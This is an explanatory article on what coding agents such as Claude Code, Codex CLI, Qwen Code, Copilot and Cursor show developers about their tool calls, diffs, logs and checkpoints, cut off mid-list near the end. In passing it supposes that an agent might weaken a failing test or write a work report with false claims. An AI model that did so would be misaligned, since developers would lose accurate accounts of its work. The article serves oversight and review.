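# How coding agents show developers their tool calls, commands and diffs

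## What a coding agent does and what records it leaves

A coding agent is a program that does software work for a developer. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses each step, and the program around it carries the step out by opening or searching files, running commands, changing code or testing it. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the agents that GitHub offers under the name Copilot. An agent takes a whole task, such as a bug report, and returns changed files, whereas older AI coding tools only completed the line or block that a developer was typing.

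In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for marks that coding agents leave, such as configuration files and signatures on changes. They estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of the projects had adopted agents as of 21 February 2026. Developers can turn off many of these marks, so the estimate may be too low, but the search rules can also produce false matches.

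Agents tend to work in the background while the developer does something else, and the makers of each product choose which steps to display. The developer may therefore not be able to find out afterwards what the agent did.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. It can't open a file or run a test. The program around the model, called the harness, does those things for it. Robbes and colleagues describe much the same cycle as Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account by an OpenAI engineer:

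1. The harness sends the model the developer's request, together with a list of the tools on offer.
2. The model replies. If the task needs an action, the reply contains a tool call: the name of a tool and its arguments, in a fixed format that the harness can parse.
3. The harness may stop and ask the developer to allow or refuse the call. This is an approval prompt. Under auto-approval no prompt appears, because a rule, a second model that checks the call, or a blanket setting lets it through.
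4. The harness runs the call and adds whatever comes back, the tool result, to the conversation.
5. The harness sends the lengthened conversation to the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies without a tool call.

In Bolin's example, the model requests the "shell" tool with the command `cat README.md` (which prints that file) and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command and appends the output under the same identifier as the request. The shared identifier lets anyone with the full list match each action to its outcome.

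A refusal also goes into the conversation. Anthropic explains in its guide to the loop that when a developer or a rule denies a call in Claude Code, the model receives a rejection message in place of the result and typically tries another way or reports that it could not proceed. Anthropic also explains there that the harness can run several reading calls at once but runs edits and shell commands (commands typed to the operating system) one after another, which matters for anyone who wants the exact order of events.

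Some tool calls start a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions and its own tool calls. The main model gets back only the subagent's final summary. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them, and in 48% of the Claude Code sessions the agent handed at least one task to a subagent. Long runs also lose detail, because a model can take in only so much text at once. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and a model that describes its work at the end of the run relies partly on that summary.

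*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathered 635,886 sessions from GitHub's agent platform. Sessions with a log averaged 45.6 tool calls, of which 39.9% were file operations and 37.4% were shell commands. Baumann and colleagues, whose sessions come mostly from Claude Code on developers' own machines, found that shell commands made up more than 45% of calls.

### Three kinds of product

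Terminal agents, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, run in the text window where developers type commands. They work on the developer's machine and can do roughly what the developer can do there. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, as of 23 November 2026, Claude Code can run any command the developer could.

Agents inside code editors such as VS Code appear in a panel next to the code. They also change files on the developer's machine. VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development* describes this as interactive work that needs the developer's active participation.

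A developer assigns a cloud agent a bug report or writes it a short request, then usually waits while it works on a remote machine. The agent delivers a branch (a separate line of changes) or a pull request (a proposed set of changes that others can review before anyone merges it into the project). GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* contrasts its cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, with "agent mode", which edits files locally.

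The three kinds of agent can share one harness. According to Bolin, the same harness drives Codex in the terminal, in the cloud and in the VS Code extension, and Anthropic describes Claude Code the same way. The interface and the place where the code runs change, so when two versions of one product give a developer different amounts of information, the agent loop is probably not the cause.

### Four things a developer can look at

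The live display is what appears on the screen while the agent works. The harness draws it and shows only part of the run. According to Anthropic's guide, programmers who build their own interface on Claude Code's loop can handle only the final result, each tool call as it happens, or a live stream of text. The run is the same in all three cases.

The harness also writes the session log, a stored and ordered record of prompts, tool calls and tool results. Claude Code saves each message, call and result as a line in an unencrypted text file in the developer's home folder. According to Anthropic's description of that folder, which covers version 2.1.288, Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days by default, and a developer can stop it from writing them. A developer might do so because any password that a command prints is also saved in the log. For cloud agents, the platform keeps the log.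 GitHub's web page shows an abridged version, while the version that Richards and colleagues downloaded contained the prompt, the agent's reasoning text, every call with its arguments and result, and token usage (tokens are the units of text that models process).

A diff lists the lines added to and removed from files. A version control program, nearly always Git, produces it by comparing two states of the project, without using the model's account or the harness's list of calls. The diff is therefore a reliable record of what changed in the code, but it doesn't show how the changes were made. If a shell command rewrites a tracked project file, Git's diff shows the new lines but not the command. If the agent writes a function and then deletes it, the function doesn't appear in the diff.

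A harness may also keep its own snapshots of files, which can cover less than Git does. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's checkpoints, which let a developer undo changes, track edits made with the file-editing tools but not changes made by shell commands, and usually not edits made by subagents.

The work report is the agent's account of its work, which the model writes in its closing message or in a pull request description. In Anthropic's example of a test repair, the run ends with the message "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now", which would match the run's log. But no step of the loop compares the closing message with the earlier tool calls, so a work report can contain false claims.

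Agents also leave smaller traces in projects, such as a line in a commit (a saved set of changes) that names the agent as co-author. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues dozens of these traces. They are good evidence that an agent took part, but they give little information about what it did.

### An invented example with fourteen tool calls

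In this invented example, a developer asks a terminal agent to fix a program that swaps the day and month when it imports invoices, so that 3 April becomes 4 March. The agent makes 14 tool calls.

| Call | Tool call | Tool result | In the diff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the project for `parse_date` | Matches in three files | No |
| 2 | Read `dates.py` | File contents | No |
| 3 | Read `importer.py` | File contents | No |
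| 4 | Read `test_dates.py` | File contents | No |
| 5 | Search for `day_first` | One match, in `settings.toml` | No |
| 6 | Read `settings.toml` | File contents | No |
| 7 | Read `README.md` | File contents | No |
| 8 | Shell: install the package `freezegun` into the developer's home folder | Success message | No |
| 9 | Shell: run the date tests | 1 failed, 8 passed | No |
| 10 | Edit `dates.py` | Edit applied | Yes |
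| 11 | Edit `test_dates.py` to add a test | Edit applied | Yes |
| 12 | Read `dates.py` again | File contents | No |
| 13 | Shell: run the date tests | 10 passed | No |
| 14 | Shell: delete `/tmp/invoices.csv` | Nothing | No |

The agent closes with this work report: "Fixed the swapped day and month in `parse_date` and added a test. The date tests pass."

That is all true, and the diff, which contains the changed line and new test from calls 10 and 11, is also correct. But a reviewer who reads both still doesn't know that the agent installed a package on the developer's machine or deleted a file from a temporary folder. If the project's list of required packages doesn't include `freezegun`, the tests will pass for this developer and fail for a colleague who has never installed it, and neither of them could tell why from the diff.

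Four of the fourteen calls change something, which is close to the 30% that *EPISTEME* (2026) found among 6,998 calls in 400 completed runs with two models. *EPISTEME* describes a system in which every tool call carries a declared purpose. Nearly all of the changes in those runs went through file-editing tools, and the models labelled only 137 of 3,714 shell commands as changing anything. The models assigned these labels themselves, and they could easily have labelled a test run that leaves files behind as observation. Even so, a typical run probably contains fewer outside changes than this example.

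### Four levels of visibility

Products differ in how far they put each piece of a run out of sight. Four levels cover the cases:

- Shown by default: the developer sees it without doing anything.
- Expandable: a key press or a click brings it up.
- Log only: the interface doesn't offer it, but the session log contains it.
- Not recorded: no display and no log contains it.

Different parts of one tool call can be at different levels. In the example, a product might show "Read 5 files" by default, reveal the five names on a key press, and keep the contents only in the log.

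Some information is never recorded. The agent in the example deleted `/tmp/invoices.csv` without opening it, and the delete command prints nothing, so the log contains the command but not the file's contents. Claude Code's checkpoints can't restore the file either, because a shell command deleted it. Information that exists only in the log is lost when Claude Code's 30-day retention period ends, unless the developer has kept a copy.

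### What it means to reconstruct a run

A developer can reconstruct a run if the surviving records answer six questions:

1. Which files did the agent read?
2. Which commands ran, and in what order?
3. What output came back?
4. What changed in the code?
5. Who or what approved each action?
6. What changed outside the project?

The list leaves out the model's reasons, which developers often want, because the records include them too inconsistently. According to Bolin, Codex passes along the model's reasoning in encrypted form with a short readable summary. Baumann and colleagues have reasoning text for only about 6,600 of their almost 18,000 sessions.

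For the date bug, the diff contains the answer to only the fourth question. The work report records that some tests ran and passed, but not which command ran them or that an earlier run failed. A complete session log contains the answers to the first three questions and also the two edits.

The number of approval prompts for the same fourteen calls depends on the permission mode. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before file edits and shell commands, which makes six prompts here if no rule already allows any of them. In the mode that accepts edits, the installation and the two test runs would still require approval. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews most calls in the background and blocks calls it judges risky instead of asking, so the developer might see no prompts. Anthropic made auto the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in version 2.1.283.

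A company can export a separate stream of events from Claude Code that includes each permission decision, but someone has to turn the export on. According to Anthropic's documentation, the event distinguishes a person's choice at a prompt from a decision by a hook (a script that the company or developer attaches to the loop). Any other call allowed without a prompt is labeled "config", whether the reason was a project rule, a personal rule, a company policy, the current mode, a permission granted earlier in the session or a tool that counts as harmless. The event doesn't identify which of these applied, so for call 8 a developer could learn that no human approved the installation but not what allowed it.

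Answering the sixth question requires inference even with a perfect log. The log contains the command that installed `freezegun` and the success message. An installer can also add other packages or run its own scripts, but these appear in the log only if the installer printed them. How much this matters depends on the product. GitHub's platform starts every cloud session in a fresh sandbox, a sealed-off temporary machine, so a stray package there never reaches the developer's laptop. A terminal or editor agent that works directly on the laptop leaves the package installed there.

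## What terminal agents show, collapse and store

A terminal agent prints its work in the same window where the developer types. Fourteen tool calls with complete results, including the contents of several files, could fill dozens of screens. Terminal agents therefore shorten much of their output, and the developer can press a key, click or type a command to see the rest.

By default, Claude Code shows a short view and Qwen Code, the terminal agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, shows a detailed one. Developers can switch to the other view in both tools. Codex CLI's default seems to fall somewhere in between.

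### Claude Code's normal view and transcript mode

Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, which compares Claude Code with the company's own Qwen Code, reports that as of June 2026 Claude Code sums up tool output in a single line and adds the hint "(ctrl+o to expand)" when there is a lot of it. Calls to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an agent to other programs, get even less space. Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, as of May 2026, gives "Called slack 3 times" as an example of a collapsed line. Those calls might have searched old messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, or posted new ones for colleagues to read, and the collapsed line doesn't show which.

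Ctrl+O switches between the normal view and transcript mode, a separate screen with the details of each call. In transcript mode, Ctrl+E toggles "show all content". Qwen's team describes Ctrl+O as showing all tool output and the model's reasoning, but the existence of Ctrl+E suggests that Ctrl+O alone doesn't always show everything.

The developer's other options depend on how Claude Code draws its screen. The classic renderer adds lines to the terminal like an ordinary command-line program. Fullscreen rendering, which Anthropic still labelled a research preview in November 2026, takes over the whole window as a text editor does and draws only the messages in view. Some setups start in fullscreen by default, and `/tui` prints which renderer is active.

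In fullscreen rendering, the developer can click a single collapsed tool result to expand it, along with the call that produced it, and click again to close it. Only messages with more to show respond to a click. The terminal must pass mouse events to Claude Code for this to work, and iTerm2, a popular Mac terminal, does so only if a setting is on. Some developers turn off mouse capture because it interferes with copying text, especially on a remote machine, and so lose click-to-expand. Screen reader mode nearly always uses the classic renderer, so developers who rely on a screen reader mostly don't get click-to-expand either.

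Fullscreen rendering also breaks the terminal's own search, because the conversation is no longer ordinary text in the window. Transcript mode has its own search and can also output the conversation as ordinary text. Pressing `[` writes the whole conversation into the terminal with all tool output expanded, where it stays until the developer leaves transcript mode. Pressing `v` writes the conversation to a temporary file and opens it in a text editor, which is probably the quickest way to save a readable copy of a run.

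### The focus view and model-written summaries

The `/focus` command instead shows only the developer's last prompt, a one-line summary of the tool calls with the number of lines that edits added and removed, and the final answer. The final answer is a report of the work, and this view shows very little to check it against. As of November 2026 the setting persists across sessions, so the same limit applies in later sessions.

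In April 2026, in releases up to version 2.1.101, Ctrl+O opened the focus view, which hides nearly everything, in what Anthropic then called flicker-free mode. By November, the same key in fullscreen rendering opened transcript mode, which shows nearly everything, so a developer following an old tip would get the opposite of what they expected.

Claude Code also writes summaries without being asked. Anthropic describes a recap of at most 400 characters, on by default, which appears when a developer returns to the terminal after at least three minutes away and the session has had at least three turns. Version 2.1.287 added an optional feature called "You should know", in which a side agent occasionally rereads the conversation and points out one thing the developer may have missed, such as a tradeoff that the main agent made without mentioning it. The side agent has no tools, so it can't open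 files or run tests to check what it points out. Both features save reading time, but a model generates them from the conversation, so they can be wrong in the same ways as a work report.

### Codex CLI

In Codex CLI, the settings file binds Ctrl+T to opening the transcript, the detailed view, according to *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's sample configuration, as of September 2026. The transcript "shows the full event history" in a pager, a screen for scrolling through long text, according to the note on the code change that introduced it, *add transcript mode (#2525)*. Ctrl+O, which opens the details in Claude Code, copies Codex's latest answer to the clipboard, as OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* explained in May 2026.

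Codex's main view groups some calls. A developer's note in *Commit graph*, a listing from a third-party copy of the Codex source code, refers to "exploring" calls that share one entry, which updates in place as the agent works. According to the note, the Ctrl+T view includes that entry while the calls are still running. The note covers one version of the code, and later releases may group calls differently.

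Codex shows more reasoning text than Claude Code. By default, it doesn't hide reasoning, but it leaves out the raw text even when the model supplies it, so developers read a summary. This fits with Bolin's account.

As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* states that Codex "always surfaces a transcript of its actions". This applies to the interactive program. When a developer runs Codex from a script with `codex exec`, it prints the final plan and results, and provides the individual steps as structured data if the script adds the `--json` option.

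### One switch for the whole screen, or one for each item

Qwen's team describes Claude Code's Ctrl+O as a switch between two screens, a short one and a detailed one. In Qwen Code, each part of the display reads a shared setting but has its own rules for how to draw, which makes exceptions possible. When a developer turns on Qwen Code's compact mode, a group of tool calls shrinks to one line unless it contains a call that failed, is waiting for approval or was started by the developer, or a shell the developer is typing into. In the date example, this could keep the failing test in call 9 on the screen, provided Qwen Code counts a test command that reports failures as a failed call.

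The drawback, as Qwen's team points out, is that somebody has to add each new exception to the list by hand. Claude Code avoids this problem for approval prompts by drawing them on a separate layer, where they stay visible in every view. Consistent with this, prompts scroll into view even when a developer has turned off automatic scrolling, according to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation.

The document rates Claude Code's detail as "all-or-nothing" and Qwen Code's as "fine-grained", but Anthropic's documentation contradicts the first rating. In fullscreen rendering, a developer can click to expand one result and leave the others collapsed. In Qwen Code as of June 2026, Ctrl+O changed every group at once, and the team listed an expand hint for single tools as a possible future improvement. "Fine-grained" accurately describes how Qwen Code's display is built, but a developer who wants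 to read one long test result has more control in Claude Code.

In Claude Code, the setting that carries over between sessions is `/focus`, which hides more, so persistence has also become more complicated than the comparison suggests. Qwen's team describes Claude Code as always starting a new session in the compact view and takes this as a sign that detail is meant to be glanced at. Qwen Code keeps the developer's last choice, whether it shows more or less.

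Qwen's team explains the two defaults by saying that Claude Code's users are generally experienced developers who trust the tool, while Qwen Code is at an earlier stage and needs openness to earn trust. It suggests that Qwen Code might make compact the default as it matures. The team offers no user data to support these guesses, and the developers who protested in February 2026, when Claude Code stopped showing file names, were presumably experienced too.

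### What the diff views leave out

Claude Code's `/diff` command takes its view of the current state from Git and its views of single turns, labelled T1, T2 and so on, from the agent's use of the file-editing tools. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, if the agent changes a file with a shell command, the change appears in the current state but not under the turn in which it happened. A developer who checks a run turn by turn could miss it.

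In fullscreen rendering, the command opens a panel beside the conversation. From version 2.1.287, the panel opens automatically once the agent starts editing, if the terminal is at least 144 columns wide. It refreshes after each edit and each shell command. The panel hides test files and generated files, and it folds changes from before the session into one line at the bottom. Clicking the count line for either group shows the files again.

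Leaving out test files keeps the list short, which is probably what most developers want for a large change. But an agent that can't get a test to pass might weaken the test instead, and the panel would initially leave out that edit. The test files are one click away, so their visibility level is expandable, but a developer who doesn't know the list is incomplete has no reason to click.

Codex's `/diff` prints Git's own output, including files that Git isn't tracking yet. It covers both staged changes (those marked for the next commit) and unstaged ones, so it would show nothing if an agent committed all its work as it went. Claude Code's panel can also show committed work. Pressing Ctrl+X and then B cycles through three comparisons, one of which covers everything since the branch split from the project's main line.

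### Subagents and background commands

Neither product shows a subagent's tool calls in full in its main view. In Claude Code, the developer opens the subagent's own session from a list called `/tasks`. Until recently, the list dropped subagents after they finished. The changelog for 6 November 2026 lists a new row named "Earlier in this session", from which a developer can reopen a finished subagent even after restarting the program (Anthropic, 2026). Three days earlier, Anthropic had added a notice that appears when auto mode's safety check returns no answer about a subagent's tool call. Such a case "used to leave nothing in the main view".

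From version 2.1.314, a developer who has a subagent's session open can also type `/btw` to ask what the subagent did. The model answers from that session without using any tools. The reply is a convenient introduction to a long record, but it is another account written by the model, and the calls themselves are on the same screen.

In Codex, the command `/agent` switches to a subagent's thread. As of June 2026, Codex started subagents only when the developer explicitly asked for them, so a developer who sees none in the list can usually assume that there weren't any. Codex's main view therefore shows a typical run more completely than Claude Code's does, because in Claude Code the model often decides by itself to hand work to subagents.

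Background commands also run out of view. Claude Code can start a long build or test run and do other work while it finishes, and it automatically moves most commands to the background if they reach their time limit. The model gets an identifier right away, and the output goes into a file that the model can read later. If the model never reads the file, the session log probably contains the command but not its output. Codex lists its background terminals under `/ps`, with each command and up to three recent lines of output. Three lines are enough to see whether a build is still progressing, but if many tests fail, they might leave out most of the failing tests' names.

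### Visibility in three products

The table uses the four visibility levels to classify the most common kinds of information. The dates are those of the documentation used for each column. When an agent displays a summary line, only the information in that line counts as "shown".

| Information | Claude Code (May to November 2026) | Codex CLI (May to September 2026) | Qwen Code (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
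| File reads | Summary line shown; contents expandable | Grouped entry shown; event history expandable with Ctrl+T | Shown |
| Searches | Summary line shown; matches expandable | Grouped entry shown; event history expandable with Ctrl+T | Shown |
| Shell commands | Short line shown; full call expandable | Shown | Shown |
| Command and test output | Expandable; background output goes to a file | Shown at least in part; event history expandable with Ctrl+T | Shown |
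| Diffs | Shown in a side panel if the terminal is wide and in fullscreen rendering; otherwise expandable with `/diff` | Shown; all uncommitted changes expandable with `/diff` | Shown |
| Reasoning text | Expandable with Ctrl+O | Summary shown; raw text off by default | Shown |
| Subagent activity | Expandable from `/tasks` | Expandable with `/agent` | Not covered in Qwen's comparison |

Qwen Code's column describes its default setting. Compact mode reduces everything marked "Shown" for a tool call to a summary line, except in groups that stay open, and hides the reasoning text until the developer switches back.

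No row in the table is marked "log only". For a short run that stays within one conversation, Claude Code and Codex each have a way to show most of the record on screen.

### Limits on long output

When Claude Code collapses a long test result into one line, a click or Ctrl+O shows the full text again. Some truncation, however, removes text before anyone can see it.

Codex's `tool_output_token_limit` setting limits how much of each tool result it keeps. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* describes the setting as "tokens stored per tool output" and gives an example value of 12,000. If the developer doesn't set it, Codex uses a default that depends on the model. Suppose a test suite prints 4,000 lines of 80 characters. At four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is 80,000 tokens, and a limit of 12,000 would keep 15% of it. If the one line that explains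 a failure is in the other 85%, the model works without it, and the developer can't get it from the stored result.

That short explanation doesn't make clear whether the limit also applies to the session file on disk or only to the conversation that Codex sends to the model. If it applies to both, the missing output is at the level "not recorded", and the developer would have to run the tests again. A second run may not reproduce the failure, for instance if the agent has since changed the code.

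A display can also cut text by accident. Codex's Ctrl+T view, which developers open to see more, once cut off very long lines of command output at the right edge, with no way to scroll sideways, although the main view wrapped them. The developer muyuanjin, whose note on the fix is preserved in *Agent IDE*, a third-party fork of Codex, wrote that this "made it impossible to inspect the full content" of long output. The fix wraps long lines and adds a test to keep the fault from returning.

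Claude Code's documented limits on background commands are looser. It writes the output to a file and, if the output passes 5 gigabytes, stops the command with a note explaining why. The limits on what the model receives are much tighter. Since 9 November 2026, when a background command's text is longer than 1,000 characters, notifications to the model have included only the start and end of the command, a change Anthropic made to save space in the model's context. A model that relies on these notifications to write its work report may be describing a command whose full text it no longer has.

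### Session logs on the developer's machine

Claude Code's session log would record call 9 in the date example on two lines, one with the shell tool's name and the test command, and the other with the output "1 failed, 8 passed". The model's closing message gets its own line after all the calls, so a person can compare the claim "The date tests pass" with the result of call 13, which supports it.

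The log can contain more than the program shows. When a developer resumes a session that Claude Code had compacted (replaced in part by a summary), scrolling up stops at a row that reads "Conversation compacted", but the earlier messages stay in the log. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to look up a detail there. The log also keeps what a developer undoes. `/rewind` takes a conversation back to an earlier point, and if the developer then switches renderers, Claude Code reopens from that point, "not from the longer transcript saved on disk". These are the clearest "log only" cases in Claude Code, and they tend to affect long or messy sessions, which developers are also most likely to have questions about later.

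Until 3 November 2026, Claude Code could return a short notice instead of a file's contents when the model reread a file that hadn't changed. Someone reading a log from before that date may need to look in an earlier call for the text the model had read.

Codex keeps its session files in the developer's home folder, under `~/.codex/sessions/`. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Manual* defines a session, or "thread", as the developer's prompts together with the model outputs and tool calls that follow. The command `codex resume` opens a list of recent sessions, and a resumed session keeps the original transcript, plan history and approvals. This suggests that the files record at least some of the approvals, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether they include each decision or only the permissions still in force.

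The Codex log has two weaknesses as a record. Codex encrypts the main agent's messages to subagents, so developers can't read them in the log files. And a developer who runs Codex from a script can add `--ephemeral`, which, according to the project's README, *codex rs*, runs it without saving session files. The only records of such a run are whatever the script captured and the changes in the code.

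Claude Code's log is plain text on the developer's own disk, so other people can write programs to display it, such as claude-code-transcripts, claude-code-log and claude-devtools. These viewers can show file names and full results even when Claude Code collapses them, so a developer who dislikes a change to the display doesn't have to wait for Anthropic to reverse it. They can't show anything missing from the log, though, or recover a session after the 30-day deletion. They also depend on a file format that Anthropic can change in any release.

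### The date bug on a Claude Code screen

Suppose the developer runs the date task from the earlier example in Claude Code 2.1.287 or later, using fullscreen rendering and auto mode in a terminal 150 columns wide. The agent makes its fourteen calls without any approval prompts, then stops.

The conversation now contains the developer's request, some shortened lines for the tool calls and the closing message. The diff panel beside it opened at call 10, when the agent first edited a file. It shows `dates.py` with its line counts and the changed line. The new test is in `test_dates.py`, which the panel should recognise as a test file and leave out of the list. The developer reads that the agent added a test but has to click a count line to see it.

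Like any diff, the panel doesn't show calls 8 and 14, so the installation and the deletion could appear on screen only in the conversation. Clicking the shortened line for call 8 opens the command and the installer's messages. The delete command in call 14 printed nothing, so its line doesn't respond to a click unless Claude Code shortened the command itself. A developer scrolling quickly could easily mistake that line for a routine step.

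Ctrl+O shows all fourteen calls in order on one screen, and Ctrl+E expands anything still collapsed. The developer can then see the names of the files the agent read, the test run that failed before the fix, the installation and the deletion. Checking a run of this size might take a minute or two. A session with two hundred calls would take much longer, and the developer would probably search for particular commands instead of reading through them all.

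For the same run, the focus view shows only the request, a one-line summary of the fourteen calls with counts of added and removed lines, and the closing message. One line is too short to name every command, so the developer probably wouldn't learn about `freezegun` or `/tmp/invoices.csv` there. Claude Code wouldn't write an automatic recap either, because it does so only after a session has had three turns, and this one had a single request.

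## What agents inside code editors show

An agent inside a code editor runs the same loop as a terminal agent, but it has more places to display the results. The chat panel lists the agent's steps, the open files show the changed lines, and the editor's Git panel lists the files that differ from the last commit. These displays use different records, so they can differ on what the agent changed.

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, can run several harnesses. As of 12 November 2026, VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* covers Copilot, Claude, Codex and an older harness called Local, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027. Some older advice about Copilot's "agent mode" probably describes buttons that only Local still has.

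Cursor is a separate editor, built on VS Code and designed around its agent. It is now part of SpaceX, and on 1 December 2026 its changelog had the heading "Cursor is now Grok Build", so newer documentation may use that name.

The Claude Code extension adds Anthropic's agent to VS Code as a chat panel. The panel runs its own bundled copy of the command-line program, and Anthropic says developers have to install the program separately to use `claude` in the editor's terminal. One editor window can therefore contain two different versions of Claude Code.

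### Edits inside the file

Copilot's chat panel lists the files the agent has changed. When the developer opens one, VS Code highlights the changed lines in place, and the developer can move between edits with Up and Down buttons. The developer can choose Keep or Undo for a single change, a file or all changes at once.

VS Code saves the agent's edits to disk before the developer clicks Keep or Undo, even though the buttons look like a request for permission. If the developer runs the program before choosing, it includes the agent's changes. Keep only clears the "pending" mark. Undo removes the change from the file but leaves the conversation as it was, so the model's record still contains a successful edit, and the model might later write code that depends on a line that no longer exists.

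A cleared "pending" mark on an agent's edit is weak evidence that anyone read the change. Staging a file in VS Code automatically keeps its pending edits. In Cursor, a commit now accepts all pending diffs, and Cursor has removed the setting for this behavior, according to its changelog.

In VS Code, developers can require the agent to show them the diff before it writes an edit to certain files. They choose the files with file name patterns in the `chat.tools.edits.autoApprove` setting. VS Code's example includes `.env` files, where projects often keep passwords.

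Claude and Codex sessions in VS Code have no Keep and Undo buttons. A counter above the chat box shows the number of changed files, and clicking it opens all the diffs together. In VS Code's separate Agents window, the developer can mark a file as reviewed. The mark disappears if the developer or the agent changes the file again, which makes it a better record than Keep of what a person has read, although a developer can still mark a file without reading it.

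In Cursor, the agent applies its edits automatically, and they appear in a diff view as they happen. The Inline Diffs setting determines whether a Keep button appears, a staff member explained in July 2026 in the thread *Cursor chat is not giving the keep button similar to vscode*. Cursor's newer Agents Window leans towards one review of the whole session. Another staff member wrote in the thread *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review* that developers can still accept or reject single changes, and suggested turning off Auto-Run so that the agent asks before it applies anything.

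Cursor users have reported losing the controls for reviewing the agent's edits. In *Cursor 3.5.17 removed Keep/Undo and applies Agent changes directly*, from May 2026, a user couldn't find the Inline Diffs setting. In *Review of changes done in Agent/Chat window disappears after Cursor restart*, the edits stayed in the files but the review marks vanished, as if the user had clicked Keep. These are single reports and might reflect unusual installations. But in *Keep / Undo buttons missing and “Discard to checkpoint” not reverting changes*, Cursor's reply acknowledged a known bug that removes both buttons when the diffs fail to display. In all of these cases, the agent's lines are in the file unmarked, and the developer would have to find them with Git.

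### Changes missing from the list

Copilot's list of changed files, which VS Code calls the working set, includes only changes made with supported editing tools. If the agent in the date example had fixed `dates.py` with `sed`, a command that rewrites text in files, the list would contain only `test_dates.py`, and a developer who reviewed the whole list would not see the fix. VS Code's Source Control view, which uses Git, would show both files.

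The same applies to files that a command creates by accident. If the test runs in calls 9 and 13 left result files in the project, the working set would not include them, but the Source Control view would list them as untracked unless Git was configured to ignore them.

### What a checkpoint restores

Checkpoints, the harness's own snapshots of files, restore different things in the three products.

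| Product | Project files | Conversation | Files changed by shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in VS Code (November 2026) | Affected files go back | Later turns disappear | Not restored |
| Cursor (November 2026) | All modified files go back | Messages stay | Not specified |
| Claude Code extension (2026) | Files changed with the editing tools go back | The developer chooses | Not restored |

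VS Code takes a snapshot before processing each request. According to its documentation, restoring a snapshot doesn't undo completed terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes to outside services, and the documentation recommends using Git or the outside service's own controls for those. If a command changed a file that the agent also edited with a tool, the snapshot would probably restore that file anyway, because it covers whole files.

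If the developer decides against the date fix and restores the checkpoint from just before the request, `dates.py` and `test_dates.py` return to their old text in all three products, but `freezegun` stays installed and `/tmp/invoices.csv` stays deleted. In VS Code, the restore also removes the later part of the conversation, which should include the fourteen calls, so the chat panel no longer shows the two commands whose effects remain. Cursor keeps the messages, which is better for anyone who wants to know what happened, although the conversation then describes edits that are no longer in the files.

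Cursor creates checkpoints before "significant changes" and lets the developer preview the files before restoring them. Its documentation refers to "all modified files" but doesn't specify whether that includes files that a command modified. In the thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, a staff member explained that the restore button appears only in local chats, and only if the agent edited files after that prompt. This suggests that there may be no checkpoint to go back to if the agent did all its work through the shell.

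Checkpoints are also a poor record of past changes. According to documentation from July 2025, Cursor deleted them automatically and didn't track the developer's own edits. The Timeline, the editor's built-in history of saved versions of a file, can miss agent edits because it records save events and some of the agent's writes don't cause one. In *Agent file edits do not create a Timeline/Local History entry*, Cursor's staff said this was basically expected and pointed to checkpoints instead.

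According to The Prompt Shelf's *Claude Code checkpoints rewind session management 2026*, a third-party guide, each message in the Claude Code extension has a button with three options: start a new branch of the conversation and leave the code alone, rewind the code and keep the conversation, or do both. As in the terminal program, rewinding the code undoes only changes made with the file-editing tools, which Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* lists as Write, Edit and NotebookEdit (for notebooks, documents that mix code and text).

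This limit comes from how the products build their checkpoints. Salesforce's *Checkpoints* describes how Agentforce, a coding agent, saves the workspace after every tool use, including commands, in a second Git repository normally hidden from the developer. Because Agentforce compares the files themselves, it should be able to reverse a `sed` edit, but it wouldn't uninstall `freezegun`, which is outside the workspace.

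### Where commands run

In VS Code, the agent's commands mostly no longer appear in the terminal panel. Copilot runs them in its own shell tool, and the developer reads each command and its output in the chat, according to VS Code's *Use tools with agents* as of 24 November 2026. The "Show Terminal" button, which opens the full terminal behind a command, is available only in Local and in setups that use the older terminal tool.

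That shell can also behave differently from the developer's, because it doesn't load the startup file where many people configure their tools unless the developer turns on `chat.agentHost.shellTool.initScript.enabled`. In the date example, call 8 could then install `freezegun` for one copy of Python while the developer's terminal uses another. The tests would pass for the agent and fail for the developer on the same machine, even though the chat showed a successful installation.

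Output from long commands may also be incomplete. In Local, the model can set a time limit, and when the limit runs out VS Code returns the output collected so far. A work report about a slow test suite might be based on only part of the suite's output. VS Code's *AI settings reference*, from August 2026, also lists a preview setting, off by default, that shortens large outputs before the model receives them, for instance by removing installation progress.

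Cursor runs commands in the first terminal profile it finds, unless the developer picks another. In August 2025, Cursor promised "real-time output display" in *Terminal*. By version 2.6.11, in March 2026, the chat shortened each command to one line that the developer could expand, and a user complained about this in *Uncompacting agent command execution*.

Google's Antigravity, another agent-centred editor, seems to have gone further and removed live terminal output from the chat. In an undated post on Google's forum, *Hard-removing terminal visibility wasn't simplification. It was abandoning your real users*, a user complains that an update took the output away with no setting to bring it back. The user had started asking the agent whether a process was still running, and guesses that Google made the change because casual users don't need the output. In *Cannot See Agent's Terminal*, KPR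 reported that a link to the agent's terminal had disappeared, but this may have been a fault, since KPR's commands didn't seem to run at all.

### What the chat panel folds away

As of 18 November 2026, tool call details in VS Code's chat start out collapsed, according to VS Code. Four settings change what the developer sees, and the defaults below are from August 2026:

- `chat.agent.thinking.collapsedTools` is set to `always`, which puts tool calls into collapsible groups. With `off`, each call stays separate.
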